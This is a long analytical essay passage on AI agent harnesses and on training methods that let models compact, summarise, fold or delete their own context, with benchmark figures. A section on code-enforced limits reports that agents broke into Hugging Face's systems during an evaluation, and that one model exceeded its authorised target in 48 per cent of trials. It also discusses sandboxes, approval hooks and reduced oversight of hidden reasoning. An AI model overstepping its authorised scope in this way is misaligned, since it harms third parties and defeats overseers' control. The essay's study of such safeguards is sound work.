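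In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticised the benchmark's official harness for discarding Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so how much compaction contributed is unknown.

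At "max" effort, Astra gained 36 points at two-thirds of the cost with no change to its weights, which is a very strong result for those who think the harness stays essential. But OpenAI says of working with retained reasoning and summaries, "This is how our models are trained". On that account, the Standard harness removed conditions that the model was trained to depend on, and the Provider Adapter restored them. The code that keeps old reasoning and starts a summary can be quite simple, and the skill of using that material would be in the weights, as the other side claims. Supporters of that side can add that a newer model raised the score in the Standard harness from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

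An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing a model trained with these features to an otherwise identical one trained without them. If $S(m, h)$ is the score of model $m$ with the features on or off, the contribution of that training is

$$[S(\text{trained}, \text{on}) - S(\text{trained}, \text{off})] - [S(\text{untrained}, \text{on}) - S(\text{untrained}, \text{off})]$$

A result near zero would mean that any similar model benefits equally from a better memory. OpenAI and ARC Prize have measured only the first bracket. Even a large difference would not prove that the model had learned to summarise, because OpenAI writes "we summarize it and continue" without saying what writes the summary.

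Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this kind of joint development will become common. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude's behaviour, while outside companies don't have the same access to the model. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the researchers' benchmarks, though their data don't establish that joint training was the reason. If it was, a new model could perform better in its maker's harness but worse in other companies' harnesses.

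### Limits enforced by code

The argument from control does not depend on any of these scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, assigns all reasoning to the model and has the harness carry out tool calls and enforce "sandboxing", which confines the agent to certain files and connections. Vaughan describes approval policies in Codex as "circuit breakers". Codex can also run a small program called a hook before each tool call to block an action that breaks a rule. Like a circuit breaker, the hook works without a diagnosis of what caused the problem.

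In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI concludes that users can delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

That is a large improvement, but a score of zero does not rule out a small failure rate. If a model commits no violations in $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 trials that is 1 per cent, or up to 100 violations in 10,000 similar tasks. The estimate also covers only situations like those tested, whereas a sandbox without network access blocks forbidden connections even in situations that nobody thought to test.

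Enforced limits also have weaknesses. Code can check a file path or a network address, but it cannot easily judge whether a permitted edit is what the user wanted. The agent must also be unable to change the limits. In Vaughan's example settings, the agent may write only to one workspace folder, which protects the rules as long as they are stored outside it. Automatic improvement of harnesses raises a similar issue. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) first optimises a harness program that compresses the history. It then alternates between training the model and rewriting a second program that adds guidance, while the tools and the action format stay fixed. A developer who automates harness work this way would have to keep the permission checks in the fixed part.

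Keeping such checks may do little harm to performance. Among the 35 Qwen Code releases, changes to the model connection and to context management were most often associated with worse results, while changes to security components were neutral or safe. This is only a correlation within one harness, but it suggests that a team could delete much of its performance code and keep the checks.

The practical objection to rigid gates is that they tire people out. The strictest Codex policy that Vaughan describes sends every tool call to a person for approval. Qwen Code averaged between 7 and 14 tool calls per bug, depending on the release, so under a similar policy its user would have to make that many decisions for each bug, most of them about harmless actions. A user who has approved the last hundred requests will probably approve the next one without reading it. Fixed rules can also block legitimate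 work, and people tend to switch off rules that do. For example, one of Vaughan's sample hooks is meant to prevent writes to paths that do not exist, but if applied literally it would also stop the agent from creating a new file.

Approval fatigue is a good argument against asking the user to approve everything, and it explains why Anthropic now has a second model review tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode. It is a weaker argument against limits that don't interrupt the user, such as a sandbox that blocks access to the production database. A sensible arrangement would set a small number of these hard limits and let the model judge when to ask within them.

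### Where the views part

The two sides disagree about whether training adds anything to a good prompt and well-designed code. A trained model that beats its untrained version in a bare loop doesn't settle this, because better harness code might have produced the same gain without training. *Harness Annealing* (2026) proposes a fairer test. It starts training in a harness that supplies tools, a stored record of progress, a prescribed workflow and a check before the agent may finish. It then withdraws these supports in stages and evaluates the model in harnesses with more and less support. If the model still works in an orderly way without the workflow, it has learned to do that part of the harness's job.

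They also disagree about whether a learned behaviour transfers. Qwen calls a tool that Goose does not have, and Astra scores much lower without its usual memory, so there is reason to doubt that it always does. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tests each of four harnesses with each of five models on three benchmarks to find out which advantages persist when the task changes. If trained behaviours fail outside the harness used in training, companies will have to keep that harness or a very similar one, even after the model has learned to do much of the harness's work.

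The remaining dispute is about whether people can still see and control what the agent does, and higher scores may come with less oversight. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's memory consists of notes that anyone can read, including the shorthand it invented for tracking the games. It scored far higher in the Provider Adapter, where its memory includes reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

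## How models are trained to summarise their own context

At least three developers say they train models to keep working through compaction, but they disclose very different amounts. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through a process called compaction". OpenAI also says that Codex compacts a session automatically as it nears the window's limit, and that the model worked on some internal test tasks for more than 24 hours. It doesn't disclose what the training rewarded, what writes the shortened history or how an otherwise identical model would perform without this training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7 per cent for its predecessor. But OpenAI ran the newer model at a higher reasoning setting and had also updated the underlying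 model, so the difference doesn't measure what the compaction training added.

The other two developers have published procedures. In a blog post and a technical report, Cursor describes how it trains its coding model, Composer. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *CompactionRL* and report that it was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Three of them worked on the method as interns at Z.AI. The paper's experiments use two smaller models, and it gives no separate figures for GLM-5.2.

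A model can summarise its context when prompted, but without training for this it may solve fewer tasks than it would with its full history. *DeLoop* (2026) tested an untrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 300 synthetic tool-use tasks. The model solved 31.7 per cent with its full history and between 24.0 and 27.0 per cent with summaries, depending on which of six summary prompts the harness used. It got stuck repeating actions in at least half of the runs with summaries, compared with 29 per cent of those without. Rewording the prompt recovered about two percentage points at most. The full history still fitted in the context window, so the tests measured the harm from compaction but not its benefit on longer tasks.

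### Composer's chain of summaries

Cassano and Rush describe a four-step loop in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. Composer works on a task until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens. The harness then inserts a request to summarise. Composer thinks about the summary in a scratch space and writes it. Finally, the harness combines the summary with information it tracks itself, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries, and Composer continues the task from this shorter context.

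Cursor runs the same loop during training, so one rollout can be a chain of several generations linked by summaries. Every token the model wrote in the chain receives the final reward, so the update makes the chain's summaries, edits and tool calls more probable if the chain does well and less probable if it does badly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) traces the technique to an earlier model, Composer 1.5. According to the report, Cursor compares each rollout with others on the same problem, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation, because that would magnify trivial differences when all the attempts are equally correct.

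This rule for assigning credit is simple to implement but crude. Suppose a summary omits the path of an important file, and the agent spends ten tool calls finding the file again before it fixes the bug. The bad summary receives the same credit as the fix. Training can discourage such omissions only over many rollouts, because the chains that contain them fail more often or lose reward for wasted effort.

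Cassano and Rush compare Composer's trained summarising with a carefully tuned prompt, as evidence that the training works. The tuned prompt runs to thousands of tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and it produces contexts of more than 5,000 tokens on average. Composer's prompt contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. In one example, Composer reduced a history of more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 while working on a version of the game *Doom* for a simulated processor. Self-summarising also saves computation, because the model can reuse the stored results of processing the history.

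On CursorBench, the company's internal set of coding tasks, Cassano and Rush tested triggers of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. They report that self-summarising "consistently reduces the error from compaction by 50%". They do not define this error in their text, but the natural reading is the score lost relative to a run with the full history:

$$E = S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{compacted}}$$

On that reading, a 50 per cent reduction in error could mean a large or small gain in score. If the full history scored 60 and the tuned prompt 56, halving the error would bring Composer to 58, a gain of two points. If the tuned prompt scored 40, the gain would be ten points. Cassano and Rush do not state the scores in their text, and Cursor's later report repeats the claim of a consistent reduction but omits the 50 per cent figure, so the figure is best treated as the company's own claim.

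It is also unclear which model wrote the summaries for the tuned prompt. If the trained Composer wrote them, it may have done worse because it had never been trained with that prompt.

### How CompactionRL works

Li and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Let $C$ be the context budget and $|h_t|$ the length of the history after step $t$. Compaction starts when the remaining space falls below a threshold:

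$$C - |h_t| < T_{\text{comp}}$$

In the experiments, $C$ is 64,000 tokens for GLM-4.7-Flash and 80,000 for the larger GLM-4.5-Air, and $T_{\text{comp}}$ is 10,240. The harness then appends a fixed instruction to the history. It asks for a detailed summary under nine headings, from the user's request to the errors so far and the next step, and for exact commands and error messages where they matter. The model being trained writes this summary, $S_t$, and the harness builds a new context:

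$$h'_t = [\,s,\ u(S_t),\ z_{t-1},\ z_t\,]$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, and $u$ is a template containing the summary and an instruction to continue. Each $z$ is one turn, consisting of the model's reply and the resulting output, so compaction never separates a tool call from its result. The harness normally keeps the last two turns word for word. The summarising instruction includes the user's original request, which the summary has to carry forward because the formula has no separate term for it. The harness allows up to three compactions, so a rollout can use up to four windows of text.

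Compaction divides the rollout into segments where the model works and segments where it summarises. All segments receive the same reward, which depends only on whether the task succeeded. Li and colleagues decided against a separate reward for good summaries because a hand-made measure might miss details that turn out to matter. A preliminary experiment supports the assumption that the final result depends on the summaries. They used an unchanged GLM-4.7-Flash for the work and varied only the model that wrote the summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5 per cent of a set of coding tasks with its own summaries, 49.0 per cent with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5 per cent with those of Qwen3.5-27B.

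Segments differ greatly in length, which affects how much each one counts in an update. CompactionRL uses the standard PPO objective and averages it over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(s,i) \in \mathcal{M}} \min\left(\rho_{s,i}\hat{A}_{s,i},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{s,i}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_{s,i}\right)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ contains every token that the model wrote in the batch. $s$ now numbers the segments, and $i$ numbers the tokens within a segment. $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" is PPO's usual limit on each update. Dividing by $|\mathcal{M}|$ gives every token equal weight. If the average ran over segments instead, a 1,000-token summary would count as much as a 20,000-token segment of coding, so each summary token would have twenty times the weight of a coding token. A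 rollout with three compactions would have seven segments and count seven times as much as a rollout with none.

The remaining problem is how to discount the reward over time. Li and colleagues use PPO with a critic and one rollout per task, partly because GRPO has to wait for the slowest rollout in every group and compaction makes running times more uneven. At each token, the training code calculates how far the outcome exceeded the critic's estimate $V$ for the current context $x_t$:

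$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

A method called generalised advantage estimation then adds up these differences over the following tokens, giving less weight to those further away:

$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}$$

To process segments in parallel, the code makes this calculation within each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of every one. A token written just before the first compaction then appears to be a few steps from success, even if thousands of tokens of work lay ahead. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying the local advantage by a factor that depends on $N_{>s}$, the number of trained tokens after segment $s$:

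$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A_{s,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

Take an invented rollout of 1,000 trained tokens. Li and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the response length. With $l = 1{,}000$, this gives $\lambda = 1 - 1/1500$. For a token in a segment that 750 trained tokens follow, the factor is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1500}\right)^{750} \approx 0.61$$

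Without the correction, the factor would be 1, as if the task had ended with that segment.

The choice of $l$ strongly affects the factor. If $l$ is the length of the whole rollout, the factor can't fall much below $e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$, so even the first summary keeps about half its weight. If $l$ were the length of the summary alone, a 1,000-token summary followed by 20,000 tokens of work would get a factor of almost zero.

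Li and colleagues describe the correction as an approximation. It discounts the final reward by the same amount as one continuous rollout would. But it also shrinks the rest of the local advantage, including the change in the critic's estimate at the next token, which an exact calculation would count in full. An exact calculation would have to pass values back from each segment to the one before it, so the code could no longer process the segments in parallel.

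### Results on two GLM models

Li and colleagues tested their models on 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three test runs.

| Reinforcement learning | Compaction during the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
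| none | no | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| none | yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| ordinary | no | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| ordinary | yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL without summary loss | yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved Flash's programming only while its history stayed intact. When the harness compacted that history, Flash's SWE-bench score fell from 52.5 to 48.2, below that of the untrained model. This suggests that working from a summary is partly a separate skill. On Air, however, ordinary training raised scores, and compaction raised them further. CompactionRL still did best on Air, but it beat ordinary training with compaction by 3.9 points on SWE-bench, compared with 7.8 on Flash.

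The most informative control, the run without summary loss, trains the model on compacted histories but leaves the summary tokens out of the update, so the model learns to use summaries but is not directly trained to write them. Including the summary tokens added 1.5 points for Flash and 1.9 for Air on SWE-bench, which is three or four tasks out of 200, and 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air on Terminal-Bench. For the models in this comparison, the standard deviation across repeated tests was at most 2.8 points, so the Terminal-Bench gain for Flash is convincing and the other three gains are suggestive. Li and colleagues also repeated the training with two random seeds and report similar performance, but give no figures.

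Even this control doesn't fully isolate summary writing. The model uses the same weights to write summaries and to do the work, so training on the work alone can change the summaries too. Li and colleagues could have tested the fully trained model with summaries from the untrained one, but they report no such test. It would be useful because, in their preliminary experiment, untrained Flash scored 55.5 per cent with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, almost the same as the 56.0 per cent it scored with its own summaries after CompactionRL.

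Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 grade the summaries on 79 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5. The model trained with CompactionRL averaged 3.52 and the model with ordinary training averaged 3.30. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.42. The largest gain was in preserving the task's requirements. Usefulness for continuing the work, which is closest to what the reward is supposed to encourage, rose only from 3.05 to 3.15. On tasks where both models compacted, the CompactionRL model succeeded 38.10 per cent of the time and the other model 28.57 per cent. These percentages would match 8 and 6 successes in 21 tasks, so the gap may be as small as two tasks.

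The results depended heavily on the details of the update. Without the token-level loss, Air scored 60.0 per cent on SWE-bench, about the same as before training. Without the correction across segments, it scored 63.0 per cent. A developer who only adds summaries to an existing training setup may therefore see no benefit, even with the same reward.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a larger window could replace compaction. After ordinary reinforcement learning with a 160,000-token window, Air scored 64.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 22.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench, both lower than after CompactionRL with an 80,000-token window. But CompactionRL can use up to 320,000 tokens in total over its four windows, twice as many. When they gave the CompactionRL model the 160,000-token window and switched compaction off, its SWE-bench score dropped to 61.8 per cent, so some of what it had learned was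 evidently useful only with compaction.

Memorisation may distort all the SWE-bench figures. According to Cursor's report, OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that frontier models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. This affects comparisons between versions of one model less than it affects leaderboards. But if a GLM model had memorised some fixes, it would need its history less on those tasks, and the benchmark would understate the damage from a poor summary. The Terminal-Bench results therefore deserve more weight.

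### SUPO and ReSum

Earlier work had already used the final reward to train a model's own summaries. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, present SUPO, a method that first appeared in 2025. The model summarises its history when it reaches a length limit, which *ContextPilot* (2026) sets at 95 per cent of the maximum input in its reproduction of the method. Each token's probability depends only on the context that the model had at that moment. The gradient for the whole rollout is therefore a sum over its segments:

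$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(\tau) \sum_{s} \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{s,i} \mid x_{s,i})\right]$$

Here $y_{s,i}$ is a token that the model wrote, $x_{s,i}$ is the context before it, and $A(\tau)$ is the advantage of the rollout $\tau$. Existing training software can treat each segment as an ordinary sample. The model writes the summary at the end of one segment, and the summary becomes part of the input to the next.

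SUPO assigns the same advantage to every segment and, unlike CompactionRL, has no critic to distinguish between them. On function-calling and search tasks, Lu and colleagues report much higher success rates than with standard training, with a working context of the same size or smaller. On difficult search tasks, results improved further when they allowed the model more rounds of summarising than it had experienced in training, so what it had learned was not limited to a fixed number of windows.

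GLM-4.5-Air trained with Li and colleagues' own implementation of SUPO scored 61.8 per cent on SWE-bench and 21.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench, well behind CompactionRL. It also scored slightly lower than when it was trained with ordinary PPO and used compaction only during testing. Either GRPO works poorly for these long coding tasks or the reimplementation was weak, so the comparison is not a fair test of how SUPO handles summaries.

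SUPO does not update the model on rollouts that reach the overall limit before finishing, so that the model does not learn to avoid long attempts. In small tests, Cursor found no benefit from excluding these rollouts, and it keeps them in. It adds that self-summarising makes them less common.

In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) use one model to search the web and another to summarise the history when it nears the context limit. To build the summariser, they collected over 9,000 summaries written by the larger model GPT-OSS-120B and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate them. They then applied reinforcement learning only to the search agent, giving every segment of a run the same advantage, calculated from the final answer. This stage can teach the agent to work from summaries but not to write them.

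Because the summariser is separate, Wu and colleagues can test summary writing on its own by comparing the summariser before and after fine-tuning, with the same agent and trigger. With the small agent WebSailor-3B, success rose from 27.5 to 35.3 per cent on GAIA, from 6.9 to 13.7 on a Chinese version of BrowseComp, and from 4.2 to 6.8 on the original BrowseComp. With the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor, success rose only from 45.6 to 47.3 on GAIA and fell from 24.8 to 24.1 on the Chinese test, but it rose more than the small agent's on the original BrowseComp, from 12.2 to 16.0. Training can therefore improve summary writing, at least through imitation, though the gain depends on the agent and the test.

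Reinforcement learning on the agent produced mixed gains. The 30-billion-parameter agent scored 33.3 per cent on the Chinese test, compared with 29.3 under ordinary GRPO training, and 18.3 on BrowseComp, compared with 15.0. Its GAIA score was 48.5 under both. But the same agent without any reinforcement learning scored 51.5 on GAIA and 18.8 on BrowseComp when GPT-OSS-120B wrote its summaries. On those two tests, a better summariser helped at least as much as training the agent, which fits the result for untrained Flash with Qwen's summaries.

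*SUMONE* (2026) goes further in separating the two roles by training a 2-billion-parameter summariser independently of any particular agent or harness. It reports a 70 per cent cut in task costs for a performance drop of 0.04. The skill of summarising is in the separate model's weights rather than the agent's, so for an agent's developer the summariser is another component of the harness.

### A more direct reward for summaries

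All these methods for training a model's own summaries rely on the final result to judge them. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, argue that this is a noisy signal, because many later actions and further compactions come between a summary and the result. They propose that after a good summary, the model should behave as it would have with the full history. They let the model continue from the summary and then calculate, for each token, how much its probabilities would have differed with the full history $h_t$ in place of the compacted one $\tilde{h}_t$:

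$$D_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}_t, c_j)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, c_j)\big)\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $c_j$ is the text since the compaction, up to token $j$. Alongside the task reward, training gives the summary a higher reward when the distortion $D_t$ is low, and also uses the distortion to push each later action towards what the model would have done with the full history. The method needs no extra rollouts. However, the full history isn't always a good target. If it contains an old mistake that would have misled the model, a summary that usefully leaves the mistake out still counts as distorted, which is a good reason to keep the task reward.

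With a 32,000-token window and training on the task reward alone, Qwen3.5-4B scored 58.2 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, a research test, and 46.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. *RECAP* reached 62.8 and 51.1. With only the part of *RECAP* that rewards summaries for low distortion, the research score fell to 56.7 and the coding score rose slightly to 47.9. The gain came from combining that reward with training on the later actions, so learning to write summaries and learning to use them seem to depend on each other.

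These experiments also compare compaction with a long window more evenly, because four windows of 32,000 tokens add up to the 128,000 that Jiang, Brbic and Moor gave a model trained without compaction. That model beat *RECAP* on both the research test (scoring 63.8) and the coding test (55.5). When the total budget is the same and the full history fits in the window, keeping it still works better than learning to summarise it. Like Flash but unlike Air, the model trained on the full window got considerably worse when it had to compact.

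### Short summaries and growing ones

Composer's summaries are a fifth as long as those from the tuned prompt, while CompactionRL's get longer and more detailed during training. These results don't necessarily conflict about what a good summary contains, because Cassano and Rush compare the trained model with a different prompt, while Li and colleagues compare a model with itself earlier in training. Composer's summaries could also have grown during training and still be much shorter than the tuned prompt's 5,000 tokens.

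The summarisation prompts also differ. CompactionRL's prompt specifies nine headings to be filled in detail, while Composer's contains little more than a request for a summary. Cursor's harness also carries the plan and the list of remaining tasks forward separately, so the summary doesn't need to repeat them.

CompactionRL rewards only correctness, so a longer summary lowers the reward only if it makes failure more likely. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The penalty counts tokens for thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final messages, as well as the number of calls and turns. Cursor does not list summary tokens. If they are counted under another name, the penalty directly favours short summaries. Otherwise it could favour either shorter or longer ones, since a longer summary that saves several tool calls would reduce the penalty.

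In CompactionRL, summaries grew when their tokens counted in the update and shrank when they did not. In *RECAP*, the training signal strongly affected length even with the same model and prompt. On the research test, summaries averaged 1,146 tokens with the task reward alone, 1,788 with the added reward for summaries, 468 with only the added training on later actions and 709 with both. The version with the longest summaries scored lowest, and the version with both additions scored highest. On the coding test, however, the best version wrote the longest summaries, at 1,003 tokens, so length is a poor guide to whether a model has learned to summarise well.

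### What starts the summary

In all of these published methods, the harness starts compaction based on a token count. Cursor inserts its summary request at a fixed length, CompactionRL acts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, and SUPO, ReSum and *RECAP* also use length limits. OpenAI says a session compacts automatically near the limit, which would fit the same design, though the company doesn't say what makes the decision. In the published methods, training has improved how models write summaries, how they use them, or both.

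The model can still influence the timing indirectly. After CompactionRL, GLM-4.5-Air needed fewer compactions and fewer tool calls per task, probably because better summaries left it with less to rediscover. But it didn't learn when a summary would be useful. It can't delay compaction until it has finished tracking down a bug, or compact early after completing a subtask.

Wu and colleagues chose a fixed trigger because they wanted predictable behaviour and thought most agents in 2025 could not reliably initiate context management themselves. They name this ability as a goal for future work. *AutoCompact* (2026) classes CompactionRL as "length-triggered" and instead gives the model an action for starting compaction itself. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding* lets the model branch off a subtask and fold the steps away afterwards. Training with such actions can also shape when the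 model manages its context.

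## How models learn when to branch, fold and discard context

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) describes a model from ByteDance's research group Seed that learned through training when to use two calls, "branch" and "return", to manage its own context.

### Branching off a subtask

In one example, a user asks for a change to a function in a Python project. The agent starts by planning in a main thread. To find the function, it calls "branch" with a short description of the subtask and detailed instructions. The harness opens a temporary context that begins with everything in the main thread so far. There the agent searches the project and reads files until it knows enough, then calls "return" with a message that reports what it found. The harness removes the steps between the two calls, so the main thread keeps only the "branch" call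 and the returned message from this subtask. The agent can then open one branch for the edit and another for the tests.

Formally, the model chooses each action $a_i$ from the task $q$ and a folded version of the history:

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i}))$$

Here $\tau_{<i}$ is everything that happened before step $i$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the fixed code that folds finished branches. The harness does the deleting, but the model's calls determine where a fold begins and ends and what survives it. A branch resembles a subagent that inherits the main thread's context. The main thread waits while the branch runs, and a branch cannot open further branches.

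### Rewards for folding well

When Sun and colleagues trained a model with only an outcome reward, it did not learn to fold properly. It did bulky work in the main thread until the budget ran out, and it started the next job inside an old branch instead of returning from it. Their training method, FoldGRPO, therefore adds a penalty $Q$ for particular tokens.

Once the main thread fills more than half of the working context, every token in the thread gets $Q = -1$, except in turns that open a branch. This discourages long searches and file reads outside branches. A small model, GPT-5-nano, compares each branch's instructions with its returned message to check whether the agent did work outside the subtask. If so, all tokens in that branch get $Q = -0.2$. Tokens in a turn with a failed tool call get $Q = -1$.

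Each token's score $S$ combines its penalty with the reward $R_i$ of the whole rollout, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$S_{i,t} = \max(0,\ R_i + Q_{i,t})$$

The training code then turns this score into an advantage as in ordinary GRPO, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight rollouts succeed, an ordinary token in a successful rollout has an advantage of about +1.73, a token in a branch that drifted gets +1.27, and a token in an overfull main thread gets −0.58, the same as if the rollout had failed. The penalties change nothing in a failed rollout, because the score cannot fall below zero, so FoldGRPO penalises poor organisation only in rollouts that succeed.

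The first penalty also contains a threshold. The model starts the branch, but the researchers used the reward to train it to treat a half-full main thread as a reason to branch, so part of the programmer's guess about timing has moved from the harness into the training.

### A context one-tenth the size

The tests ran Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters, on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage solved.

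| Agent | Largest context (tokens) | Training | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32,768 | GRPO | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Full history | 327,680 | none | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| Full history | 327,680 | GRPO | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summary when full | 32,768 | none | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Summary when full | 32,768 | GRPO | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 32,768 | none | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folding | 32,768 | GRPO | 56.7 | 56.4 |
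| Folding | 32,768 | FoldGRPO | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Sun and colleagues claim that an agent that folds its context matches or beats one that keeps its full history, while using an active context one-tenth the size. On programming, the folding agent solved three more tasks out of 500 than the trained full-history agent, so the two are about level. On research, it answered 12 more questions out of 150 correctly, a more substantial lead, though the test is small.

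The tenfold figure compares the limits on what the model can see at one time. The limits on total tokens were equal, because ten branches of 32,768 tokens add up to 327,680. The folding agent also made more tool calls, averaging 96.5 per programming task compared with 55.4. It needs much less memory at any moment, but that does not make it ten times cheaper to run.

Plain GRPO improved the folding agent's task scores but made it worse at managing its context. Its programming score rose from 49.2 to 56.4, while the share of runs that finished within the limits fell from 78.1 to 61.2 per cent. On research questions, its main thread nearly doubled in length, to 22,285 tokens. With FoldGRPO's penalties, 96.2 per cent of programming runs finished, and the main thread averaged under 9,000 tokens on both tests. Although the model had trained with at most ten branches, it used 32.6 on average when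 the researchers combined fifty questions into one task.

### Rewriting every turn and deleting on demand

In *MEM1*, an earlier method by Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), the model rewrites its memory at every turn, so it does not have to learn when to do so. The model writes an "internal state", which mixes what it needs to remember with reasoning about the next step, and then a search query. When the result arrives, it writes a new state from the old state, the query and the result, and the harness deletes the older material. The reward depends only on the task and includes nothing for brevity. The model learns what to keep because it loses any fact that it leaves out of the new state.

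Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on tasks that combined two questions, then tested it on up to sixteen. Between two questions and sixteen, its peak context grew only from about 640 to 1,040 tokens. On sixteen questions, MEM1 answered an average of 1.97 correctly, compared with 0.40 for a model of the same size that had the same prompt and context deletions but not the training. Training clearly helped, though some of the gain may come from better searching rather than better context management. But MEM1 answered 1.87 correctly when given eight questions, so doubling the number of questions added almost no correct answers. This is partly because it was limited to 20 turns, and many of the questions need two searches each.

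*Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes MemAct, which lets the model decide when to delete context. Each past step has an identification number. To delete steps, the model calls a tool named Prune&Write with their numbers and a note to replace them. The harness removes the steps and adds the note, which gets its own number so that the model can delete it later. The model can therefore discard steps after they turn out to be useless, whereas an agent that opens a branch has to plan the deletion before starting the work.

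Instructions alone were not enough to produce this behaviour in the models of the time. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored the tool, called it repeatedly, or lost track of the task after a deletion. Zhang and colleagues therefore made training examples by sending DeepSeek-V3.1 a gentle reminder when its context passed 8,000 tokens and a strict one above 16,000. They kept the successful runs, removed the reminders and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the edited runs. MemAct therefore initially learned its timing from these token thresholds, though nothing in its training examples marked them.

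Reinforcement learning could then change that timing. A success added 1 to the reward, and exceeding 20,000 tokens or 40 steps subtracted 0.1. On tasks with eight questions, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.8 deletions per task to 3.7, typically removing about six steps at once. The 14-billion-parameter model's deletions clustered at about two steps and about six. Zhang and colleagues interpret the small deletions as removing clutter during a search and the large ones as clearing up after a finished question. This pattern is consistent with a model responding to the state of its task, but the sizes of the deletions do not prove that they were well timed.

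### Training on a context that keeps changing

Deleting context complicates training. PPO and GRPO need the probability of each token given the context that the model had when it wrote that token. If the training code uses one continuous record of the run, it calculates these probabilities from contexts that the model never had. MEM1's code joins the turns into one sequence and masks attention so that each token can attend only to text that was in context when the model wrote it.

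Zhang and colleagues argue that masking is not enough. Suppose the model writes a note while a search result is in view, and the harness then deletes the result. The model's internal representation of the note still contains information from the result, even if the mask hides the result itself from later tokens. They therefore split the run at every deletion and train on each piece with the shortened text as its actual input, much as SUPO does after each summary.

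Another difficulty remains even when every context is correct. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, point out that an update to the model changes how it writes summaries, and so changes the inputs $s_t$ on which it will train next:

$$p(s_t \mid \pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}) \neq p(s_t \mid \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}})$$

If an update makes the summaries slightly vaguer, the next rollouts continue from vaguer contexts and go worse, and the following update is computed from those poor runs. Any agent's actions affect what it sees next, since a different search query returns different pages. Shao and colleagues therefore go too far when they say this feedback violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that observations do not depend on the policy. But a summary has an unusually large effect on what the agent sees, because it can replace everything the agent knew about its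 earlier work.

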